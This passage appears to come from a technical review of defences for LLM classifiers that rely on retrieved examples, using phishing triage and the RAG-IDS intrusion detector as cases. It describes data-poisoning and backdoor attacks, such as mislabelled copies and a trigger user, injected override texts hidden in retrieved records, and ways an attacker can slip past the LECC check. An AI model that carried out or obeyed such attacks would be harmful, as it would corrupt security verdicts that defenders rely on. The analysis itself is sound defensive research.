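In their hate speech example, the model gave random words from the tweets a probability of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". A tweet with raw probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 would be labeled "hate" before correction. Dividing each raw probability by the one for random words gives 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0 for "neutral", so the verdict becomes neutral.

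The choice of method made a large difference on three sets of tweets about hate, irony and offensive language. The figures are macro-F1 scores in percent.

| Model and prompt | Uncorrected | Zhao and colleagues' method | Fei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 examples | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 8 examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, 8 examples and an instruction | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

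The last row had the smallest gain, 4.0 points. Its setup is the closest to a modern classifier because it combines an instruction-tuned model with a written instruction.

Both methods estimate the correction for a specific set of examples. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the examples or their order changes the probabilities for the empty text. Their prompts used the same examples for every item, but the triage tool retrieves new ones for each email.

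Suppose the team estimates the correction once, using a mixed set of examples, and the model gives random email words a 40% probability of phishing. For a new email, the system retrieves five benign examples, which would lower the probability for random words to 15%. If the model gives the new email 30%, the old 40% cut-off classifies it as benign, although it should be classified as phishing because the right cut-off is now 15%. Recalculating the correction for every email with 20 random texts takes 21 model calls per email instead of one.

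Even a fresh correction would miss much of the copying effect, because random words don't resemble any stored email. Testing with them measures how the mix and order of labels push the verdict, but not how strongly a near-copy does. Dividing by P̄ can also discount useful evidence, such as when most neighbours are phishing because the search correctly matched the email to a phishing campaign. Calibration also requires the model's probabilities, and if the vendor hides them, the team has to estimate them from repeated answers, which multiplies the number of calls again.

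### Judging with one example at a time

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keep the retrieved texts apart so that a bad one can't affect how the model reads the others. They call this isolate-then-aggregate. In the simplest version of this method, the triage tool would make five calls, each with the new email and one retrieved example, and then count the five verdicts.

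Suppose an attacker adds *m* examples, pushing the *m* lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top-k. The verdicts from the other *k* − *m* genuine examples can't change, because each comes from a separate call. The attacker therefore controls only *m* votes. The winning verdict is guaranteed to hold if it leads by more than *m* among the *k* − *m* genuine votes, whatever the planted text contains.

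| Vote before the attack | Remaining four votes | Vote after one planted example | Does the verdict survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4–0 | 4–1 | Yes |
| 4–1 | 4–0 or 3–1 | 4–1 or 3–2 | Yes |
| 3–2 | 3–1 or 2–2 | 3–2 or 2–3 | Only if the lost vote was for the losing side |

The same reasoning applies to the votes the tool observes. If at most one of five examples is bad, a 4–1 or 5–0 majority gives the same verdict that genuine examples would have given, but a 3–2 majority may not. Five examples offer no protection against the three planted copies from the earlier attack, because only two genuine votes remain. With ten examples, seven genuine votes remain, and the verdict survives if at least six of them agree.

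Xiang and colleagues tested the vote on 100 multiple-choice questions with ten passages each, one of which the attacker could control. Whatever the attacker put in that passage, the vote was guaranteed to give the right answer on 71% of the questions with Mistral 7B and 69% with Llama 2 7B. Without an attack, Llama 2 was right 78% of the time with voting and 79% with all the passages in one prompt. Voting took only 1.63 times as long as a single call because each of its ten calls processed just one passage. The triage tool could slow down more, since every call would have to repeat the instruction and the whole email.

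Even when the count is right, the guarantee covers the verdict's stability, not its correctness. The five calls use the same model and email, so if the model already classifies the mailbox warning as a routine notice, all five may answer "benign". The proof also assumes that repeating a call gives the same answer. With random sampling, a vote near 50% can change between runs even if the examples stay the same.

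Classification also differs from question answering in that a single passage can contain the answer to a factual question, but a single past email can't settle whether a new one is phishing. Given one example per call, the model also can't compare a forged notice with a genuine one. Xiang and colleagues allow several passages per call, which restores some context but leaves fewer votes. With all the passages in one call, a single bad one can decide the answer.

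An example may also have more influence alone than among several. Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-3 keep repeating the label of its only example. In the log-odds illustration, three mislabelled copies together reversed the verdict on the mailbox warning. In separate calls, each copy would lower the log-odds only to +0.2, a 55% probability of phishing, and all three votes would narrowly favour phishing. But if an example's pull rises from 0.8 to 1.2 when it is alone, each call ends at −0.2, or 45%, and all three votes narrowly favour benign. If every call copied its example's label, the method would give the same result as the neighbour vote but need five model calls.

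One remedy would be to give each call both a phishing example and a benign one, so the model could compare them. Five calls would need ten examples, and one planted entry would still affect only one vote. Nobody appears to have tested this on a security classifier.

### Sending disagreements to a person

The last safeguard is to classify each email twice, with and without retrieved examples, and to ask an analyst when the verdicts differ. Analysts will then also review emails where retrieval corrected the verdict. In the code audit by de Oliveira and colleagues, retrieval and its accompanying rules corrected many errors and introduced none, so this check would have sent about 20% of the cases to a person even though the assisted verdict was right. Before adopting it, a team should run both versions on labelled emails and count how many verdicts retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong.

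The log-odds illustration gives an idea of the protection. The mailbox warning gets a "phishing" verdict 73% of the time without examples and 20% of the time with the three mislabelled copies. One run of each kind leads to these outcomes:

| Without examples | With examples | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Phishing | 15% | Blocked |
| Phishing | Benign | 58% | Analyst decides |
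| Benign | Phishing | 5% | Analyst decides |
| Benign | Benign | 22% | Delivered |

The check reduces the chance of delivering the email unreviewed from 80% to 22%. Taking the majority of five runs of each kind would reduce it to 12%, but would take ten calls per email. The check can't help with an email that the model reliably misjudges on its own, because both verdicts will be wrong. A team that uses separate calls could send 3–2 votes to the same queue.

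Analysts should judge the email before they see the retrieved examples, since false labels also misled the students in the study by Yu and colleagues. An attacker could also target the queue by filling it with borderline cases, so the tool needs a default for emails that nobody has time to review, such as delivering them with their links disabled.

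## Judging a defence on a poisoned intrusion detector

Apurba and colleagues built a defence into their intrusion detector, RAG-IDS, to move suspicious records down the list before the language model reads them. They report a "recovery" of 100% under light poisoning and 57% under the heaviest. But the same tables show that, beyond the lightest poisoning, the detector did about as well or slightly better without the defence.

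RAG-IDS has a store of 2,000 flows, 200 each from benign traffic and nine kinds of attack, such as exploits, reconnaissance and worms. Some are synthetic, because the researchers had added artificial examples of the rare classes to the training data from which they drew the records. The software writes each flow as a line of text with 17 values, such as duration, packet counts and ports, and adds the stored label. For each new flow, the search returns five records. Mistral-7B receives these, followed by the new flow, and outputs one of the ten class names.

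The poisoned entries are copies of attack records, relabelled "Benign". They keep the embeddings of their originals, so they rank high whenever a similar attack comes in. At 30% poisoning, the attacker adds 600 copies to the 2,000 records.

### Three suspicion scores

The defence computes three penalties for each candidate record. The similarity score penalises a record *r* that hardly resembles the new flow *q*:

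*s*₁ = max(0, 0.40 − sim(*q*, *r*)).

The label-embedding consistency check, or LECC, penalises a record whose label doesn't fit its embedding. Before the attack, the software averages the embeddings of each class to get a class centre. Let *d*(label) be the distance from the record to the centre of the class it is labelled with, and *d*(nearest) the distance to the closest centre. If those are different classes,

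*s*₂ = [*d*(label) − *d*(nearest)] / [*d*(label) + ε],

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If they are the same class, the check only looks for outliers, meaning records that lie unusually far from their own centre.

The injection score looks for hidden instructions:

*s*₃ = 0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × *g*.

Here *m* is 1 if the text matches any of ten suspicious patterns and 0 otherwise, and *g* is its highest cosine similarity to eight sample injection sentences. The software then ranks the candidates by

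new score = retrieval score − 0.3 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃).

Suppose an attacker copies a port scan into the store and labels it Benign. Its embedding lies 0.80 from the Benign centre and 0.50 from the Reconnaissance centre, which is the nearest. LECC gives it

*s*₂ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 0.375.

If its retrieval score was 0.95 and the other two penalties are zero, its new score is 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.84. A correctly labelled scan with a score of 0.90 and no penalty now ranks above it. (These numbers are invented.)

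How far a record falls in the ranking depends on the scale of the retrieval scores. RAG-IDS merges an embedding ranking and a keyword ranking by reciprocal rank fusion, which in its usual form gives scores below about 0.04. On that scale, a penalty of 0.11 would send the copy below every unpenalised candidate. A team that adopts the formula should check the scale before copying the weight of 0.3.

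### Recovery compared with doing nothing

Apurba and colleagues tested the defence on 499 flows, about 50 per class, and repeated each test with three random seeds. The table gives the average macro-F1. The last two columns show this average divided by 0.270, the score of the undefended system with a clean store.

| Poisoning | Undefended | Defended | Undefended, share of clean | Defended, share of clean |
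|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | 100% | 102% |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 98% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 90% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 74% | 69% |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 62% | 57% |

The last column is what the paper calls recovery:

*R* = defended score with a poisoned store / undefended score with a clean store.

*R* counts both the damage that the defence repaired and the damage that the attack never did. At 30% poisoning, *R* is 0.57, but a defence that did nothing would get 0.62, so 0.57 does not mean that the defence restored more than half of what the attack destroyed.

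A better measure is the share of the loss that the defence restores:

(defended − undefended) / (clean − undefended) = (0.154 − 0.167) / (0.270 − 0.167) = −13%.

A useless defence scores zero on this measure, and a negative value means the defence added to the loss. The differences are small, and at 20% poisoning the gap of 0.014 is about the size of the variation between seeds. The results therefore don't establish that the defence is harmful in general, but they show no sign of benefit at the poisoning rates where the attack did serious damage.

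The researchers also tested each of the three penalties alone, using a single seed. At 30% poisoning, macro-F1 was 0.170 with no defence, 0.170 with only the similarity score, 0.174 with only the injection score and 0.153 with only LECC. Only LECC made much difference, and it lowered macro-F1, yet the researchers conclude that LECC is the main contributor to robustness.

The similarity score had no effect because its penalty starts only below a cosine similarity of 0.40, which is far too low for this data. All the flows follow the same text template, so their embeddings are very similar. In a separate test, the researchers estimated that a typical fifth-best match has a similarity of about 0.97 to the new flow, so the penalty would almost never apply.

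### Demotion or deletion

Apurba and colleagues also conclude that demoting suspicious records works better than filtering them out. They compared their defence with a filter that takes the 20 best matches, keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9718 to the new flow, and fills any empty places from the same 20. At 30% poisoning, macro-F1 was 0.136 with the filter, 0.155 with demotion and 0.170 with neither.

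The filter doesn't use labels, though. At 1% poisoning, when nearly every record was genuine, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.262 to 0.188, so it must have been discarding useful examples. The comparison shows that this filter is bad, not that demoting records is better than deleting them. A fair test would delete exactly the records that LECC demotes.

Demotion does have an advantage when a check wrongly flags a genuine record, because the model can still use that record. An early version of the defence treated many genuine records from rare attack classes as outliers, which left the model with less context. In a pilot with 45 flows, this version roughly halved macro-F1 at 1% poisoning, from 0.146 to 0.071.

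The disadvantage of demoting a record is that it may stay in the prompt. RAG-IDS numbers the records from 1 to 5 and puts the new flow after them. If the list runs from most to least trusted, the least trusted record comes right before the flow, where recency bias would give it extra weight.

The prompt injection test fits this explanation. The researchers added one of five hidden texts to a single retrieved record. A label flip means the text changed the verdict.

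| Hidden text | Label flips, five records | Macro-F1 before defence, five records | Macro-F1 after defence, five records | Label flips, one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System override | 1.3% | 0.230 | 0.185 | 54.5% |
| Note that analysts verified the flow | 0.6% | 0.258 | 0.267 | 44.5% |
| Administrator's order | 2.4% | 0.240 | 0.161 | 55.1% |
| Order to disregard signs of attack | 1.7% | 0.238 | 0.174 | 51.8% |
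| Hidden HTML comment | 0.7% | 0.256 | 0.261 | 35.4% |

The text rarely flipped the verdict when four clean records accompanied the altered one, but it did so 35% to 55% of the time when the altered record was alone. Demotion could not help in that case because there was nothing to reorder. So the four clean records protected RAG-IDS, while the defence made three of the five attacks more damaging.

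The researchers attribute those losses to the reordering of the four clean records. But all five texts match at least one of the suspicious patterns, so the defence should have demoted them all, yet only the three forceful commands did more damage afterwards. We would expect this result if the defence had moved each text next to the new flow. Moving the texts there might also explain why LECC lowered macro-F1 with a poisoned store but not with a clean one, where the demoted records had correct labels. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a team could do so by listing the least trusted record first or by replacing it with the next-best match.

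### A weak detector to begin with

RAG-IDS was a poor detector even before the attack, so its losses are hard to interpret. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five retrieved records included at least one of the right class for only 19% of flows. Five random draws from ten equally common classes would include one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

The top match alone had the right class for 17.5% of flows, better than the 10% expected by chance. The other four matches added only 1.5 points, so the five records probably tended to come from the same class. The cause may be the many near-duplicates that the researchers found among the synthetic records. Better labels would do little to help a model that receives five records of one wrong class.

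The reported false-positive rate of 7.5% also makes the detector look better than it was. The researchers pooled all ten classes, so the rate is not the share of benign flows that set off an alarm. Each flow counts as nine possible false positives, one for each wrong class, but a misclassified flow produces only one. A pooled rate of 7.5% therefore means the detector misclassified about 67% of flows (9 × 7.5% ≈ 67%).

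On the same 499 flows, XGBoost reached a macro-F1 of 0.678 without retrieval, and a random forest reached 0.632. Both methods combine many decision trees. They had learned from about 3.2 million flows, some of them synthetic, whereas the example store held 2,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But XGBoost beat the clean RAG-IDS by about four times as much as RAG-IDS lost to 30% poisoning. A team that wants accurate verdicts would gain far more by changing the detector than by perfecting this defence. Apurba and colleagues recommend running RAG-IDS behind a conventional detector and value it mainly for its explanations.

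Their results don't include a run of Mistral-7B without examples or a simple vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels, so it is unclear whether retrieval helped this model at all, even when the example store was clean.

### Scattered copies and aimed ones

A poisoning rate of 30% sounds extreme, but scattered copies seldom outnumber the genuine records around any one flow. At that rate the store holds 1,800 genuine attack records and 600 mislabelled copies. Suppose an incoming attack draws its five neighbours evenly from these 2,400. Each neighbour then has a 25% chance of being a copy, and the chance of at least three copies is

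10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10%.

In the other 90% of cases, most of the neighbours would still have an attack label. The true figure could be lower, because each copy has the same embedding as its correctly labelled original and the search will tend to return the two together.

It could also be higher if planted entries match the searches better than genuine ones. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a system that retrieves policy rules for missions from a store of 60 genuine rules. When five poisoned rules were added, making up 7.7% of the store, the average prompt contained about 2.65 of them. If poisoned rules were retrieved only in proportion to their share of the store, a prompt would need about 34 rules to contain that many.

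Apurba and colleagues also tried adding one or two mislabelled copies. Macro-F1 over the 499 flows stayed the same to four decimal places, which they attribute to clean neighbours diluting the copy. But the test had little chance of showing a change. The 499 searches return 2,495 records from a store of 2,000, so the average record appears in only 1.25 prompts. Two copies would therefore appear in two or three prompts, and each changed verdict would move accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who wants one particular flow to pass needs to change only one of the 499 verdicts.

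Research outside intrusion detection doesn't settle whether clean neighbours protect a targeted item. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) used a slightly newer version of Mistral-7B to answer factual questions from five retrieved passages. Planting one passage per question raised the share of replies containing the attacker's answer from 19% to 80% on one question set and from 5% to 72% on another. Those shares overstate the attack's success because they include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) found that models answering health questions could stay accurate despite misleading documents if helpful ones were also present.

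The closest evidence on aimed poisoning in intrusion detection comes from tabular models, not language models. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which read a table of labelled rows and classify new rows without retraining. Each received 2,000 labelled flows as context and had to tell attacks from benign traffic.

Scattered label errors did little harm to TabPFN-2.5 and moderate harm to TabICL. At a 20% poisoning rate, their accuracy on one dataset was 98.9% and 88.2%, respectively. The researchers then altered ten of the 2,000 rows by setting a few features to an extreme value and labelling the rows benign. When attack flows had the same extreme value in those features, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as benign and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary flows barely changed.

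The marker was deliberately unrealistic, at ten standard deviations from the mean, and real attack traffic might not be able to carry it. Every row was in the models' context, so the attacker didn't need a search to select the poisoned ones. A retriever might make the attack easier, though, because a marked flow would resemble the marked rows more than any others. Nassiri and colleagues also tried filling up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the class boundary, and this didn't consistently reduce performance. That is mildly reassuring about attacks that use only true labels, but they tested just one way of choosing the rows.

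Overall accuracy can hide an attack aimed at one class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that misclassifying every item in the targeted class can lower overall accuracy by at most β, that class's share of the test items. In its experiment, changing 48 training labels (0.5%) made a classifier mistake trucks for cars 95.7% of the time, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) found a similar result with security alerts in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. They fine-tuned two language models on data in which every alert from a user called Alice was malicious but labelled benign. Both models then classified 82.7% of ordinary alerts correctly, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, but missed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The overall score should have raised suspicion anyway, because about 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign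 and always answering "benign" would have scored slightly higher.

### An attacker who knows the check

LECC can catch relabelled attack records only if they lie far from the Benign centre. An attacker who knows this would plant records that are already close to it, such as those from a slow scan that resembles normal traffic. If the port scan in the earlier example lay 0.49 from the Benign centre and 0.50 from the Reconnaissance centre, LECC would not penalise its false label. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may get past LECC and leave them for future work.

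*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps an attacker. It studied image classifiers and falsified training labels, but its main check also compares each item with the centres of the classes. When the attacker didn't know about the check, deleting the images it flagged and retraining the model reduced the attack's success from 95% to 24% on a task involving dogs and cats. When the attacker chose which labels to falsify to stay below the check's threshold, the check found only 1.4% of the falsified labels.

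A cruder check, which compares neighbours' labels as Wilson's rule does, still found 58.5%. It was also harder to evade. Under the same limit, the attacker could place only five false labels without triggering it, compared with 579 for the centre check. Yet switching to the neighbour check didn't clearly make the retrained model safer. The team therefore has to measure how many attacks still succeed, even when the detection rate is high.

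The test of LECC also assumes that the team computes the class centres before any poisoning. If the copies were already in the store, they would distort the centre they are compared with. The store has only 200 genuine Benign records. At 10% poisoning, the attacker adds 200 false ones, so half of the records used to compute the Benign centre would be attacks. At 30%, three quarters would be. The copies would then match the centre better, and the genuine benign records would match it less well.

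The way the researchers inserted the copies may also have made them easier to catch. RAG-IDS adds the label to the text of each stored record. If the embedding is computed from text that includes the label, an original exploit record's embedding partly reflects the word "Exploits", and the copy keeps that embedding even though its label is now "Benign". A real system would probably compute a new embedding from the altered text, which could place the record closer to the Benign centre.

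### A checklist for any defence

These six checks apply to any defence of an example store, including one for the phishing triage tool.

1. Run the same items four ways, with a clean and a poisoned store, each with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong used this design on an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved passages. On one set of 100 questions, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. With clean passages, it increased the number of such replies by 12. A composite score that compares the effect of poisoning with and without the defence counted those 12 as an improvement. The researchers then read the 40 changed replies and found that 14 of the 20 new ones only mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. The defence was therefore better than the raw count suggested, which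 is a reason to inspect changed outputs by hand.

2. Count missed attacks on chosen targets. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a useful design for malware detectors. It selects 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, prepares mislabelled samples aimed at each one, and reports the two groups separately. For the triage tool, the team could choose 30 phishing emails, plant three benign-labelled copies of each, and count how many of the 30 get through. It should also report how often the copies reach the prompt. *RAGuard* (2026) calculates attack success only over questions for which the search returned a poisoned document, which was 190 of 1,000 at 30% poisoning. Success on half of those would be 50% by that measure but 9.5% of all questions.

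3. Measure the cost on clean data, class by class. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a detector that caught 98% of attacks but also raised alarms on 25% to 58% of harmless cases, depending on the model. A check with that false-alarm rate would flag roughly 350 to 800 of the triage store's 1,400 benign emails. The cost in time matters too, but LECC and the other two penalties added only about 5 milliseconds to a verdict that took 1.9 seconds.

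4. Give the attacker the defence. The testers should have its code and thresholds, and they should be able to revise their planted emails until some get past it. A test that uses only attacks designed before the defence existed gives an upper limit on its protection.

5. Calibrate it twice, once on entries that the team has verified by hand and once on a store that already contains planted ones. If the protection disappears in the second case, the team needs a trusted set of emails that no outside feed or user report can alter.

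6. Compare the whole system with a strong conventional detector, the same language model without examples, and a vote among the neighbours. Each one that learns from stored cases should face the poisoned data as well. In the study by Nassiri and colleagues, the marked rows never fooled XGBoost, but only because the researchers had trained it on clean data.

The last check may lead a team to stop using the language model for the verdict. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, attacked a system in which a random forest labels the traffic. ChatGPT-5 Thinking then uses retrieved descriptions to explain the detected attack and suggest countermeasures. Altering those descriptions couldn't change the label, but it made the advice worse. On one dataset, the average score from a panel of language models fell from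 9.69 to 8.62 out of 10, and the researchers' own ratings fell from 9.67 to 8.43.
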